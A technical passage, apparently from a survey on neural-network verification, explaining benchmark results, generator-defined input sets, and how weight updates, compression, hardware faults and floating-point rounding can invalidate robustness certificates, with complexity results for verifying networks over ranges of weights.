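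"Decided" means the tool either proved the property or found a counterexample. The figures don't estimate how often a verifier would succeed on ordinary images. For CIFAR-100, the designers removed the images that CROWN could handle without branching, so the benchmark is harder than a random sample. A longer time limit would probably raise the figures.

The largest network in the competition, an image classifier called VGG-16, has 138 million parameters and 150,528 inputs. The competition allots six hours for its 18 problems, an average of 20 minutes each. Some problems let only one pixel vary, and others let all the pixels vary.

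The input sets for images are tiny compared with the changes that occur in a camera's view. In the MetaRoom benchmark, the network's decision has to stay the same when a robot's camera moves along one axis or turns about another. The examples of permitted movement in the benchmark's description are 0.01 mm and 0.00025 degrees. A robot leaves that range as soon as it starts to drive.

Even the best verifier can fail to reach an answer on small neighbourhoods. For another benchmark, the designer ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The verifier left 2,994 of the 60,000 problems undecided. The undecided share was highest, at 14.3%, for a network whose neighbourhoods had a radius of 2/255, and only about 1.3% for the two networks with a radius of 8/255. These results are consistent with the argument about larger sets, because the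 designer had trained each network to be provable at its own radius.

Memory is another limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tested CROWN on a network with 4,096 inputs and one hidden layer of 262,144 neurons. That layer's weights take up about 4 gigabytes, and the calculation needed nearly 27 gigabytes to handle 2,048 inputs at once. Splitting it between two graphics processors halved the memory each one needed. This helps with large networks but doesn't change the number of cases in branch and bound.

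### Letting a generator describe the inputs

If nobody can write a formula for snow or fog, a network can learn one from pictures. Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, developed this approach, which the benchmark with slanted digits later brought into the competition. They train a generator G on pairs of images, one unaltered and one altered. The generator takes an image x₀ and a list of numbers z, and returns an altered version of x₀. The input set is

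S(x₀) = {G(x₀, μ(x₀) + σ(x₀)·z) : ‖z‖ ≤ δ}.

Here μ and σ are two more networks. For a given image, μ outputs the numbers that produce a typical alteration, and σ determines how far those numbers usually vary. A larger δ allows less typical alterations. As in that benchmark, the verifier treats G and the classifier as one network, with z as its input.

The method introduces a technical difficulty because image generators usually end with a sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped function that keeps each pixel value between 0 and 1. A CIFAR-10 generator has 3,072 of them. Unlike a ReLU, a sigmoid is curved, so it cannot be split into a finite number of exactly linear pieces. Wu and colleagues first bound each sigmoid between two straight lines and search for a counterexample. If the search finds one that the real network could not produce, they add a bound made of two line segments that excludes it, then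 search again. For one pair of fog generator and classifier, this raised the largest δ they could prove from an average of 0.273 to 0.287 and the average time from 34 to 141 seconds.

Wu and colleagues then tested classifiers with ordinary training. For each type of alteration, they took the first 100 test images that the classifier got right and counted how many they could prove robust.

| Images and alteration | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
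|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| Digits, slant | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, brightness | 97 | 96 | 86 |
| CIFAR-10, fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |

The same value of δ can produce a mild alteration with one generator and a strong one with another, so only comparisons within a row are reliable. For fog, the average time rose from 34 to 256 seconds as δ grew. A missing proof may mean that the classifier fails on some generated image or that the verifier could not decide.

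Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is only as good as the generator. They suggest examining each counterexample to see whether the classifier or the generator is at fault. If the picture doesn't look like fog, the generator needs more training. This check can expose unrealistic images that the generator produces, but no counterexample will reveal realistic images that it leaves out. For example, if G cannot generate dense fog with headlights shining through it, the proof may succeed without covering such images.

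Wu and colleagues cite an earlier result that, if training goes well, a real altered image has a high probability of lying within a small distance β of one that the generator can produce. But the proof covers the generated image, and the real one may still lie just outside S(x₀). Adding a neighbourhood of radius β around every generated image would close this gap, but then thousands of pixels could vary independently again. The result also applies only to images like those used to train the generator. A new camera or a different climate can make both the generator and the classifier out of date.

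S(x₀) also contains only altered versions of x₀, so a proof about fog on one street does not cover the next street. To cover new scenes, the generator has to draw the whole scene, as it does in two of the competition's benchmarks. In one, it draws the view from a car with another vehicle ahead. Its five inputs are the distance to that vehicle and four numbers that control the surroundings. A second network estimates the distance from the picture, and its estimate has to stay close to the distance the generator received.

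In this benchmark, the generator's input also supplies the correct answer. The same idea could replace "all images containing a pedestrian" with every picture a generator can draw when its input places a pedestrian on the road. The requirement to brake would then apply to a region of generator inputs, which is easy to write down, but the proof would hold only for pictures the generator can draw. Verification is also difficult even with five inputs, because the generator and the second network together have between 500,000 and 68 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved 8 of the 21 problems and found counterexamples for another 12, but each problem allows the distance and the surroundings to vary only slightly.

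### Systems whose inputs have known limits

ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system from Albarghouthi's example, is a much easier case. Its five inputs describe the distance, directions and speeds of two aircraft. Engineers can state the full operating range before deployment, because angles repeat after a full circle and aircraft have a top speed. They can also write requirements as inequalities on physical quantities, without defining what an aircraft looks like.

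The prototype consists of 45 networks with 300 ReLUs each. Researchers check four properties on all 45 networks and six more on one network each, for a total of 186 problems. When Katz and colleagues first studied them, running times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs did not finish. In the 2026 competition, three tools decided all 186 within 116 seconds each, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to 47. Better algorithms and faster hardware both contributed to the speedup.

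Even the counting argument is much weaker with only five inputs. Cutting each input's range into 64 parts gives 64^5 boxes, about a billion, and branch and bound usually needs far fewer because it cuts only where the bounds are too loose.

The input regions are large, and the certificate about distant, slow intruders covers any new traffic pattern within its region. But the requirement limits only one score. It does not establish that the network recommends the best manoeuvre, and the ten properties together leave much of the system's behaviour unconstrained.

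The cersyve benchmark goes further by requiring proofs over an entire bounded set of states. Each problem combines a controller, a model of how the controlled system moves, and a network that labels states as safe or unsafe. The verifier must prove that every state labelled safe respects the system's constraints, and that the controller never moves the system from a state labelled safe to one labelled unsafe. α,β-CROWN proved this for six of the twelve problems and found counterexamples for the other six.

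Each of these six proofs shows that a single step from any safe state leads to another safe state. A system that starts in a safe state therefore stays safe for as long as it runs. In these cases, one proof made before deployment does cover every future input, provided that the real system moves as the model predicts. A heavier load or a worn tyre can change how a vehicle moves, and the proof would then no longer apply.

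## How a change of weights voids the proof

Even a proof that covers every future input applies only to the network with the weights that were verified. When new inputs fall outside X, the proof still holds for inputs inside it, but a change of weights removes the guarantee for every input because the network now computes a different function. The function can also change while the stored weights stay the same, if the deployment hardware rounds numbers or orders calculations differently.

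### Changing one weight

The small network computes f(x) = a·ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and its certificate proves that for a = 1 no output on [−2, 2] exceeds 3. For negative inputs the output is −x whatever a is, so it never exceeds 2. For positive inputs the output is a·x, which reaches 2a at x = 2.

| a | Largest output | Output at most 3? | Does the certificate apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | yes | yes |
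| 1.4 | 2.8 | yes | no |
| 1.6 | 3.2 | no | no |

With a = 1.6, every input above 1.875 violates the requirement, although the input set and the limit have not changed. The old certificate is therefore now false.

With a = 1.4 the requirement is true, but the old calculation does not prove it, because it multiplied the range [0, 2] by 1 instead of 1.4. Repeating the calculation gives [0, 2.8] and a new proof in one line. For a large network, repeating it may take hours, and until it finishes, nobody knows whether the requirement is still true.

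Engineers can sometimes avoid repeating the verification. ReLU(x) is at most 2 on X, so raising the weight a by d raises the output by no more than 2d. The proof left a margin of 1, so any increase up to 0.5 is safe. But this argument requires knowing the margin and the neuron's range, and a verifier that returns only "proved" doesn't provide them.

### Where weight changes come from

Fine-tuning continues training a finished network on new examples, while retraining starts again from random weights. In online adaptation, the system adjusts its own weights during operation, as the path predictor does when it learns individual drivers' habits. Ordinary training lowers the average error on a set of examples but does not guarantee that every output stays inside Y.

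Engineers also prune or quantize weights to make a network smaller. Pruning the weight a from the small example network leaves f(x) = ReLU(−x). Its outputs never exceed 2, so the network still meets the requirement, even though it now outputs 0 for every positive input. Quantization rounds each weight to the nearest multiple of some step q, which changes the weight by at most q/2.

Hardware faults alter weights that nobody meant to change. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) lists attacks that flip bits in memory, transient faults in aircraft and space electronics, and variation between analogue computing devices. In a convolutional layer, the standard type of layer for images, a single faulty weight changes the calculation at every position in the image, because the layer applies the same few weights at each one.

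Faults also vary widely in size. The usual 32-bit format stores a = 1 as one sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 fraction bits. Flipping the lowest fraction bit changes a by about 0.0000001, flipping the highest fraction bit changes it to 1.5, and flipping the highest exponent bit changes it to infinity. Of the 32 possible flips, only the one that gives infinity breaks the requirement, and no proof about small weight changes would cover it.

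### How a change passes through later layers

The weight a acts directly on the output, whereas a change in an earlier layer first passes through the later ones. Suppose the first layer of the small network multiplies x by a weight w before the first ReLU:

f(x) = a·ReLU(w·x) + ReLU(−x), with a = w = 1.

At x = 2 the output is 2aw, so a change in w is multiplied by 2a when it reaches the output, and increases in both weights compound. Raising either weight from 1 to 1.25 gives an output of 2.5, which is within the limit of 3, but raising both gives 3.125. The combined size of the two changes is √(0.25² + 0.25²) ≈ 0.35, less than the 0.5 increase that would reach the limit if only one weight changed.

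Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, calculate the smallest harmful change for networks of any depth. For one input and one layer with weight matrix W, they derive an exact formula. If z is the vector entering the layer and Δv is the shift in Wz that would produce a chosen wrong output, the smallest change to W has size

‖Δv‖ / ‖z‖.

In the small network at x = 2, the last layer receives z = (2, 0), and the output must rise by 1 to reach the limit. The formula gives 1/2 = 0.5, as before. The whole change is to a because the second neuron's output is zero.

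For earlier layers, finding Δv means working backwards from the output, so the formula assumes that the later layers are invertible near the point in question. Evans and Tanner tested it on a five-layer network that sorts points in a plane into four classes. For one point, the formula gave smallest changes of 0.421 in the first layer, 0.198 in the second, 0.151 in the third, and about 0.105 in each of the last two. They then trained one layer at a time to misclassify the point, and no attempt succeeded with a smaller change than the formula gave. The formula is exact only for the chosen wrong output, and a different wrong output might need a smaller change.

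For changes spread over several layers, Evans and Tanner use a Lipschitz constant again, this time with respect to the weights. Let L_θ bound how much the scores at a given input can change per unit of change in the weights, and let ‖Δθ‖ be the combined size of all the weight changes. The predicted class can change only if

margin ≤ √2 · L_θ · ‖Δθ‖,

where the margin is the gap between the two highest scores. This is the radius formula of Brau and colleagues with weights in place of inputs. In a network without ReLUs, the constant for a single layer is the norm of the vector entering it times the norm of the combined matrix of all later layers. Changing a layer does more harm, then, if its inputs are large or the later layers amplify its output.

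Evans and Tanner applied the bound to pruning, using an 18-layer network and a single CIFAR-10 image with a margin of 2.55. At 10% pruning, the right-hand side was 1.61, so the class could not change. At 11% it exceeded the margin, but the class did not change until 17%, when the right-hand side was about 73. Between those levels, the bound could not establish that the class would stay the same. Even the 10% result is not a certificate, because Evans and Tanner estimated L_θ from the slope at the original weights, and a proof needs a constant that holds all the way from the old weights to the new ones. The result also covers only one image, whereas a certificate has to cover every input in X.

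### Retraining from another random start

Bounds on small weight changes rarely help after retraining, since two networks can behave alike on most inputs and still have very different weights. Le and Cao trained ten networks to classify digits, varying only the random numbers that started the training. The networks had almost the same accuracy, with a mean of 99.47% and a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points, but the share of 100 test images on which α,β-CROWN could prove local robustness varied far more.

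| ε | Mean share proved | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |

The gap between the best and worst networks reached 83 points. Across the ten networks that detect frost on Mars, the standard deviation was 0.198 points for accuracy and up to 11.8 points for the share proved.

The choice of ε is probably part of the explanation. The mean falls from 82% to 22% as ε rises from 0.006 to 0.008, so a slightly more robust network scores much higher in that range. Le and Cao chose a range of ε over which the results go from mostly proved to mostly unproved. At a much smaller ε, all ten networks would presumably score near 100%.

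Le and Cao also compare the spread with the gains of up to 9.85 points reported in eleven papers on certified robustness, and conclude that many of those gains are unconvincing. Their evidence does not fully support this conclusion, because they trained their networks in the ordinary way, and networks trained for provable robustness may vary less. The result does show that a manufacturer cannot use an accuracy test to determine whether a retrained network is still as robust as the old one.

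### Compression

Compression can also destroy provable robustness while leaving much of the accuracy intact. *Compression Aware Certified Training* (Xu and Singh, 2025) measures this in networks trained with SABR, an existing certified training method, and compares them with networks trained with the paper's own method, CACTUS. The table gives certified accuracy in percent before and after quantization, with each compressed network verified again.

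| Images and ε | Training | Uncompressed | 16-bit | 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.3 | SABR | 93.40 | 74.28 | 15.23 |
| Digits, 0.3 | CACTUS | 92.89 | 92.55 | 92.01 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SABR | 62.83 | 31.25 | 17.86 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CACTUS | 60.73 | 58.27 | 58.33 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SABR | 35.13 | 12.11 | 1.12 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CACTUS | 32.65 | 31.89 | 28.81 |

In the fifth row, certified accuracy fell almost to zero at 8 bits, while accuracy on unaltered images fell from 52.38% to 42.18%. The losses at 16 bits deserve an independent check because they are surprisingly large for a format that keeps about three significant digits of each weight.

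CACTUS uses training to prepare the network for rounding. At each step it finds the weight change that most increases the training loss, with each weight allowed to move by at most η, and trains the network to perform well despite that change. If η is large enough, the permitted changes include those made by rounding. But a large η reduces accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, η = 1 gave a certified accuracy of only about 15%, with or without 8-bit rounding, while η = 0.1 gave 36.27% before rounding and 16.72% after it. Xu and Singh settled on η = 0.25.

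Pruning did less damage than quantization. When Xu and Singh pruned 70% of the network by removing whole groups of weights, certified accuracy at 8/255 fell from 35.13% to 22.38% with SABR and from 34.76% to 30.41% with CACTUS. When they removed individual weights instead, the two methods' certified accuracies were within a percentage point of each other.

CACTUS only approximates the worst weight change, so it makes a proof more likely to succeed after compression but does not replace that proof. Xu and Singh still had to run α,β-CROWN on the compressed networks.

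Another approach is to prove the property for all the weights that rounding could produce. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) lets every weight in one layer vary within an interval and checks whether the network's decision can change. An interval of 0.2% of the layer's weight range corresponds to 8-bit rounding. For one layer of a digit classifier with five hidden layers, the method proved 69 of 100 images safe and left the other 31 undecided, while an earlier method proved 13 safe. The test varied only one layer at a time, but quantization normally rounds every layer, and the calculation is much slower when several layers vary.

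Tumlin and colleagues' method also leaves out the integer arithmetic that many quantized networks use to compute their outputs. In *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks*, Mistry, Saha and Biswas include it by translating the network's exact bit-level calculations into an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. The resulting proof applies directly to the quantized network and does not depend on any proof about the original.

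### The same weights in different arithmetic

Most proofs assume exact arithmetic, but deployed networks round their results. The effect of rounding depends on the order of operations. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ equals 0 because 10⁸ + 1 is rounded to 10⁸, while (10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 equals 1. Software libraries order operations differently to suit each processor, so two computers with identical weights can produce different outputs for the same image.

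Rounding can even break a property that is obvious in exact arithmetic. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of x/(|x| + 1), which some networks use in place of a sigmoid because it takes less computation. This function never decreases in exact arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to 0.93749994 at about x = 15.000003.

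A certificate still holds despite such errors if its margin is larger than the most that rounding can change any output over the whole input set. The small network's margin of 1 is far larger than its rounding errors of around a millionth or less, but the certificate still needs a proven bound on those errors. Some verifiers round their own bounds outward to ensure that the bounds contain the exact output, but the deployed network's rounded output may still lie outside them.

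*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) presented an efficient way to find counterexamples to the results of two verifiers. Complete verifiers are especially vulnerable to such counterexamples because they can prove properties that hold with almost no margin. In *TORCHLEAN*, George, Cruden and colleagues (2026) recount a 2025 argument that a verifier can be sound for a network's mathematical definition but not for the network as it actually runs.

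It was less clear whether Lipschitz-based proofs had the same weakness, since their loose constants leave some margin for error. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested a certifier whose program is proven correct and computes with exact fractions. He found false certificates for all three of its image classifiers, but only for ε between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, which is far too small to matter in practice. At the usual ε, such as 0.3 for digits, he found none.

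Murray then altered the digit classifier by adding large constants that cancel in exact arithmetic but magnify rounding errors. Its accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images at ε = 0.3. For 24 of these approved images, Murray found a permitted perturbation that changed the network's classification. A similar change to a CIFAR-10 classifier made at least 7.9% of its certificates false. Earlier work had shown that a network can contain hidden behaviour that appears only in certain computing environments.

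The deployed network can differ from the verified one in ways other than rounding. George and colleagues note that some export tools record only the operations from a single run, so the file given to the verifier omits any branch the network did not take in that run. They also mention networks left in training mode, changed image preprocessing and different rules for padding the edges of an image. In each case, the proof may be correct for the verified network but not apply to the deployed one.

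### Verifiers that account for rounding

Murray's own certifier adds a term for rounding to the usual Lipschitz check. Let m_j(x) be the lead of the winning class over class j at the image x, and let L_j bound how fast that lead can change. In exact arithmetic, x is robust if m_j(x) > L_j·ε for every other class j. The rounded network has no Lipschitz constant, because rounding can shift its output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray therefore keeps the constant of the exact network and requires

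m_j(x) > L_j·ε + D_j,

where D_j bounds the combined effect of rounding at x and at every other input in the neighbourhood. The table shows the share of test images certified for 32-bit arithmetic. For the last column, Murray also ran the network in 64-bit arithmetic before deployment, so that he could replace some worst-case assumptions about rounding with measurements.

| Images | ε | Exact arithmetic | Allowing for rounding | With measurements |
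|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.3 | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Clothing | 0.25 | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

Murray attributes the CIFAR-10 network's large loss to its inputs. CIFAR-10 images have large norms compared with the permitted change ε, and larger numbers produce larger rounding errors. The network's size does not explain the loss, since the same design lost only 1.16 points on handwritten characters.

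The check takes 2 to 16 milliseconds per image on a laptop, after up to a few minutes of preparation per network. ERAN, an older verifier that also allows for rounding, took 92 to 547 milliseconds on a graphics processor. In 32-bit arithmetic, and with a lenient count of its rounding errors, ERAN kept 99.6% of its verified accuracy on digits but 1.3% to 70% on the other four image sets.

Numerical precision matters more than speed here. Neither tool lost any certificates in 64-bit arithmetic, but neither certified any images in 16-bit arithmetic, so neither helps manufacturers who choose the shorter format to save memory and energy. Murray's method also covers only fully connected networks with simple activation functions such as ReLU.

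General software verifiers can analyse the program that runs the network, including its floating-point operations. Manino and colleagues tested eight of them on 912 small C programs, ranging from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools answered 11% correctly and 3% incorrectly, and gave no answer for the rest. They could not reliably check more than one layer at a time. The incorrect answers are a more serious problem than the missing ones, because a tool that returns false proofs cannot serve as the final check on a safety-critical system.

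George and colleagues try to remove the gap between the two networks instead. In TorchLean, engineers define the network in Lean, a programming language that also checks mathematical proofs, and use the same definition to run and verify it. An external verifier such as CROWN can still search for the bounds, which Lean then checks against that definition. The fast routines for graphics processors come from outside Lean, and users have to trust that these routines compute what the definition specifies.

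## Why one proof cannot cover every future weight setting

Engineers who expect the weights to change could try to prove the property in advance for every setting the weights may reach. Let θ stand for all the weights together, f_θ for the network with those weights, and W for a set of weight settings. The proof would have to establish

f_θ(X) ⊆ Y for every θ in W.

The certificate would then survive any update that keeps the weights inside W.

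The set W of weight settings that a proof covers usually cannot include every possible setting. For example, the network f(x) = a·ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) outputs 2a at x = 2, which exceeds any fixed limit once a is large enough. The exception is a limit enforced by the network's final operations. The output of 3 − ReLU(3 − g(x)) never exceeds 3, whatever the weights inside g, as long as updates don't change those final operations. A requirement that depends on what the network has learned needs a bounded W.

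### One calculation for many networks

An *interval network* replaces each weight with a range of values. Wei and Liu use interval networks to speed up verification during operation, but the calculation works just as well before deployment. Interval arithmetic needs only one more rule, for multiplying two ranges. The product of [l, u] and [p, q] runs from the smallest to the largest of lp, lq, up and uq. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) reports that such interval operations take at most four times as much computation as ordinary ones.

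Suppose a in the small network may lie anywhere in [1, 1.4]. For inputs in [−2, 0], the output still lies in [0, 2]. For inputs in [0, 2], it lies in

[1, 1.4] · [0, 2] = [0, 2.8].

Both results are within the limit of 3, so one calculation certifies infinitely many networks. The calculation still succeeds if the upper end of the range for a rises to 1.5, the largest value for which the requirement holds.

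The bounds become loose when more weights vary. If all four weights of the small network and its three constants (one per neuron and one at the output, all zero until now) can each change by up to r, the largest output that any of the resulting networks can produce on [−2, 2] is 2 + 6r + 3r². Interval arithmetic, with the input set split at zero, gives a bound of 2 + 7r + 4r². At r = 0.15 the true maximum is about 2.97 and the bound is 3.14, so the requirement holds but the calculation cannot prove it. The bound is too high because interval arithmetic adds the two neurons' maxima, even though one neuron is largest at x = 2 and the other near x = 0.

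Interval arithmetic also loses precision when weights are shared. A convolutional layer uses the same weight at many positions, but interval arithmetic lets it take a different value at each one, as it did with x in the earlier example of x + (−x).

A verifier can split weight ranges the same way it splits input sets, but a network usually has far more weights than inputs. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs and about 13,000 parameters. Halving every parameter's range would produce 2^13,000 pieces, or about 10^3913, so the verifier has to find the few ranges whose width matters most.

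### How small steps add up

In one of Wei and Liu's experiments, a network with 100 neurons in each hidden layer predicted a person's movements and learned from each of 100 time steps. The largest weight change per step was about 0.0005. Wei and Liu made the weight ranges wide enough for five steps of change and rebuilt the interval network whenever the weights left those ranges. The share of the input set they could verify fell from 93.67% to 93.14%. An offline proof for the whole run would need ranges wide enough for 100 steps of change.

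The following calculation illustrates what that does to the bounds. Apart from the step size, its numbers are invented. If each weight may move by 0.0005 per step, it may move by 0.05 in 100 steps. A neuron with 100 inputs of size at most 1 is then uncertain by

100 × 0.05 × 1 = 5.

For the later layers, suppose that the original weights have size at most 0.1 and that the neurons' original values were at most 1. If each value entering a layer may be off by e and each weight by d, a neuron in that layer may be off by

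100 × (0.1·e + d·(1 + e)).

The old weights pass on the error from the previous layer, and the weight changes act on values that may themselves have grown.

| Steps covered | Change per weight | Uncertainty after layer 1 | After layer 2 | After layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0005 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 5.6 |
| 5 | 0.0025 | 0.25 | 2.8 | 29 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 5 | 80 | 1,205 |

A better bounding method could reduce the figures for the later layers, but not the 5 in the first layer, because the sum actually rises by 5 if all 100 inputs equal 1 and all 100 weights rise by 0.05.

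Such an outcome is unlikely if every weight moves up or down at random, independently of the others. Each weight would then typically end up about 0.005 from where it started, and the neuron's sum would shift by only about 0.05. But a worst-case proof cannot assume independence, and weight changes during learning are often correlated. A network that adapts to one cautious driver, for instance, receives many examples that pull its weights in the same direction.

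### Weights that depend on future data

A smaller W would give tighter bounds, so it would help to know which settings the updates can actually reach. Most networks learn by *gradient descent*, which repeats the update

new θ = old θ − α · (average gradient over the current examples).

The gradient measures how fast the network's error on an example rises as each weight increases, and α is a small number called the learning rate. Each update therefore depends on the examples that arrive and on the old weights θ, which depend on every earlier update.

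Suppose the small network adjusts only a, with α = 0.05 and the squared difference between its output and a target y as the error. For a positive input x, each update replaces a by

a − 0.1 · (ax − y) · x.

If every new example has x = 1 and y = 3, then a rises from 1 to 1.2, then 1.38, then 1.542. After the third update the network outputs 3.084 at x = 2, which breaks the requirement. Every target was within the limit of 3, so checking the targets would not have prevented this.

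The order of the examples also matters. With x = 2, a target of 3 followed by a target of 0 takes a from 1 to 1.2 and then to 0.72. In the opposite order, a goes from 1 to 0.6 and then to 0.96.

Predicting the weights can be hard even if the engineers know every future example. *On the Computational Power of Online Gradient Descent* (Chatziafratis, Roughgarden and Wang, 2018) constructs a list of examples that a learner receives repeatedly in the same order. A weight of 1 stands for "true", −1 for "false" and 0 for "not yet computed". A short sequence of updates performs one logical operation on the weights. A full pass through the list evaluates a logical circuit and feeds the result into the next pass.

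The weights can thus carry out any computation whose memory grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve within such a memory limit, however long it takes. It includes all of NP, as well as the problem of deciding which player can force a win in a version of chess on boards of any size. Chatziafratis and colleagues conclude that deciding whether a certain weight ever becomes positive is PSPACE-hard, or at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE. They remark that a small modification turns this into the question of whether the weights' overall size ever passes a threshold, which engineers would like to answer before choosing W. Their main proof concerns support vector machines, a simple type of linear classifier, and they extend it to ReLU networks with one hidden layer.

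The result rules out an efficient general method for predicting the exact path of the weights, but rough bounds may still be easy to find. In the construction for support vector machines, the weights eventually stay close to a single point, but their detailed movements are hard to predict. A large enough W around that point would contain them, though the output bounds would be looser.

### Bounding the result of training

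Sosnin and colleagues compute a region for the weights when most of the training data is known. Their method, Abstract Gradient Training, follows a training run and bounds the weights it could have produced if at most n examples had been different. They developed it for cases such as an attacker corrupting some of the data or a person asking a company to delete theirs.

The method keeps a range for every weight throughout training. At each step, it runs the examples through an interval network, then works backwards through the layers to find a range for each example's gradient. It combines these into a range for the average gradient, which it uses to update the weight ranges.

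If an attacker can insert any example at all, the example's gradient can be arbitrarily large, and no finite range contains the result. Sosnin and colleagues therefore change the training procedure to *clip* gradients, which means cutting off every entry at −κ and κ for some chosen κ. For a batch of b examples, n of which an attacker may have replaced, the largest possible average gradient for a given weight is then at most

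(S + nκ) / b,

where S is the sum of the b − n largest upper bounds among the original examples. With one replaced example in a batch of 100, κ = 1 and α = 0.1, the first step can shift a weight by at most 0.002 from where it would otherwise have gone. From the second step on, the weights are themselves uncertain, so the gradients of the 99 untouched examples become uncertain as well.

With plain interval arithmetic, the ranges never narrow, even when real training would bring the weights closer together. Suppose two copies of the small network start with values of a that differ by 0.1, and both train repeatedly on the example x = 2, y = 3. Each update multiplies the difference by 0.6, so it falls below 0.001 after ten updates. Interval arithmetic treats a and its gradient as unrelated, so it multiplies the width of the range by 1.4 at each update, reaching about 2.9 after ten. Sosnin and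 colleagues also describe more precise representations that track how the weights are related, but these require solving optimisation problems at every step.

All of this assumes the same initial weights, order of examples, learning rate and number of steps. It also assumes that the training data differs from a known dataset in at most n examples. A network that learns from a stream after deployment has no such dataset, because future examples do not exist yet and all of them may be new.

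*Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker, 2026) goes further and allows every example to differ. To bound how much worse a network performs on new data than on its training data, it computes a region that contains the result of training on any dataset of a given size. Such a region could in principle serve as W.

One set of their runs used 200 training steps, a learning rate of 0.05 and clipping at 0.1. If the clipping acts on each weight's gradient separately, as in the method of Sosnin and colleagues, no weight can move farther than

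200 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 1,

whatever the data. This is the drift calculation again, except that the engineers now choose the largest step. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker acknowledge that deeper networks or longer training can make the bounds vacuous, meaning true but too wide to be useful. Larger batches help to some extent, and costlier methods can give tighter regions.

When a network keeps learning from an open-ended stream of data, the total distance its updates could move the weights grows without limit. Engineers can keep that distance finite by shrinking the learning rate fast enough, but then the network gradually stops adapting. They can also confine the weights to a certified region, which restricts the updates instead of predicting them.

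### When unknown weights multiply each other

Even after engineers choose W, exact verification of every weight setting in W may be harder than exact verification of one network. When the weights are fixed, the network is linear in any case that fixes the state of every ReLU, so a linear program can decide that case. When the weights are also unknown, each case is no longer linear, because a layer multiplies unknown weights by unknown values from the previous layer.

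In the version of the small network with an extra weight w in its first layer, the output at x = 2 is 2aw. The settings a = 1, w = 1.5 and a = 1.5, w = 1 both give exactly 3, which the requirement permits. The setting halfway between them, a = w = 1.25, gives 3.125, which violates the requirement. In a linear program, any point halfway between two permitted solutions is also permitted, so no linear program can describe the safe weight settings of this network.

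In *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, a preprint of September 2026, Adrian Wurm determines how hard the general problem is, using two complexity classes. *∃ℝ* contains the problems that a computer can quickly translate into whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. *∀ℝ* contains the problems that it can quickly translate into whether a polynomial condition holds for all real values of the unknowns. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it.

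∃ℝ contains all of NP, and most researchers believe that it is larger. One source of difficulty is that a solution may have no finite notation as a decimal or a fraction. For example, take the equations

u·u = 1, y + u = x and x·y = 1,

with all three unknowns between ½ and 2. The only solution is u = 1, x = (1 + √5)/2 ≈ 1.618 and y ≈ 0.618, and the decimals of x and y neither end nor repeat.

Earlier work had shown that deciding whether such systems have a solution is ∃ℝ-complete, even if every equation either adds two unknowns or sets the product of two unknowns equal to 1. Wurm translates these systems into networks with one input, fixed at 1, and only *identity nodes*, which output the sum of what they receive without applying a ReLU. Each unknown becomes the weight on a connection from the input to a node, so the node's value equals the unknown. For the equation x·y = 1, the network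 multiplies the value of x's node by a new weight q and uses a second connection to output q itself. An output counts as harmful only if q equals y and the product equals 1. Equations that add two unknowns need only a condition on the outputs. Some weight setting therefore produces a harmful output exactly when the equations have a solution.

Reachability with uncertain weights is ∃ℝ-complete, even for networks in which every node computes the identity function. When the weights are fixed, such a network is a linear function, and linear programming can decide reachability quickly.

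For the safety problem, Wurm adds ReLUs to compute the absolute value of the difference v between each equation's two sides. This is ReLU(v) + ReLU(−v), the function the small network computes when a = 1. The sum of these absolute values is zero if all the equations hold and positive otherwise. Proving that the sum is positive for every weight setting therefore means proving that the equations have no solution, which makes safety ∀ℝ-complete for ReLU networks.

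Restricting weights to narrow ranges does not make the general problem easier. For a network with P weights, the hardness result still holds if no weight may move by more than 1/P², 1/P³, or any other fixed power of 1/P. With 1,000 weights, 1/P² is a millionth. However, the proof of hardness uses networks that must satisfy equations exactly, which leaves no margin. If a network's margin is larger than any output change the permitted weight changes could cause, a sufficiently tight bound proves the property, however hard the worst case is.

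The result limits complete verifiers. Many of them express the problem as linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Wurm shows that when the weights are also unknowns, no encoding of this type can stay reasonably small unless ∃ℝ equals NP. Sound but incomplete methods remain available, such as splitting the weight ranges into pieces and applying interval arithmetic to each.

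In some special cases, no unknown is multiplied by another. For example, if only one layer's weights vary and the input is a single image, the numbers entering that layer are known. The method of Tumlin and colleagues can then compute the layer's possible outputs exactly. When several layers vary, the method over-approximates them.

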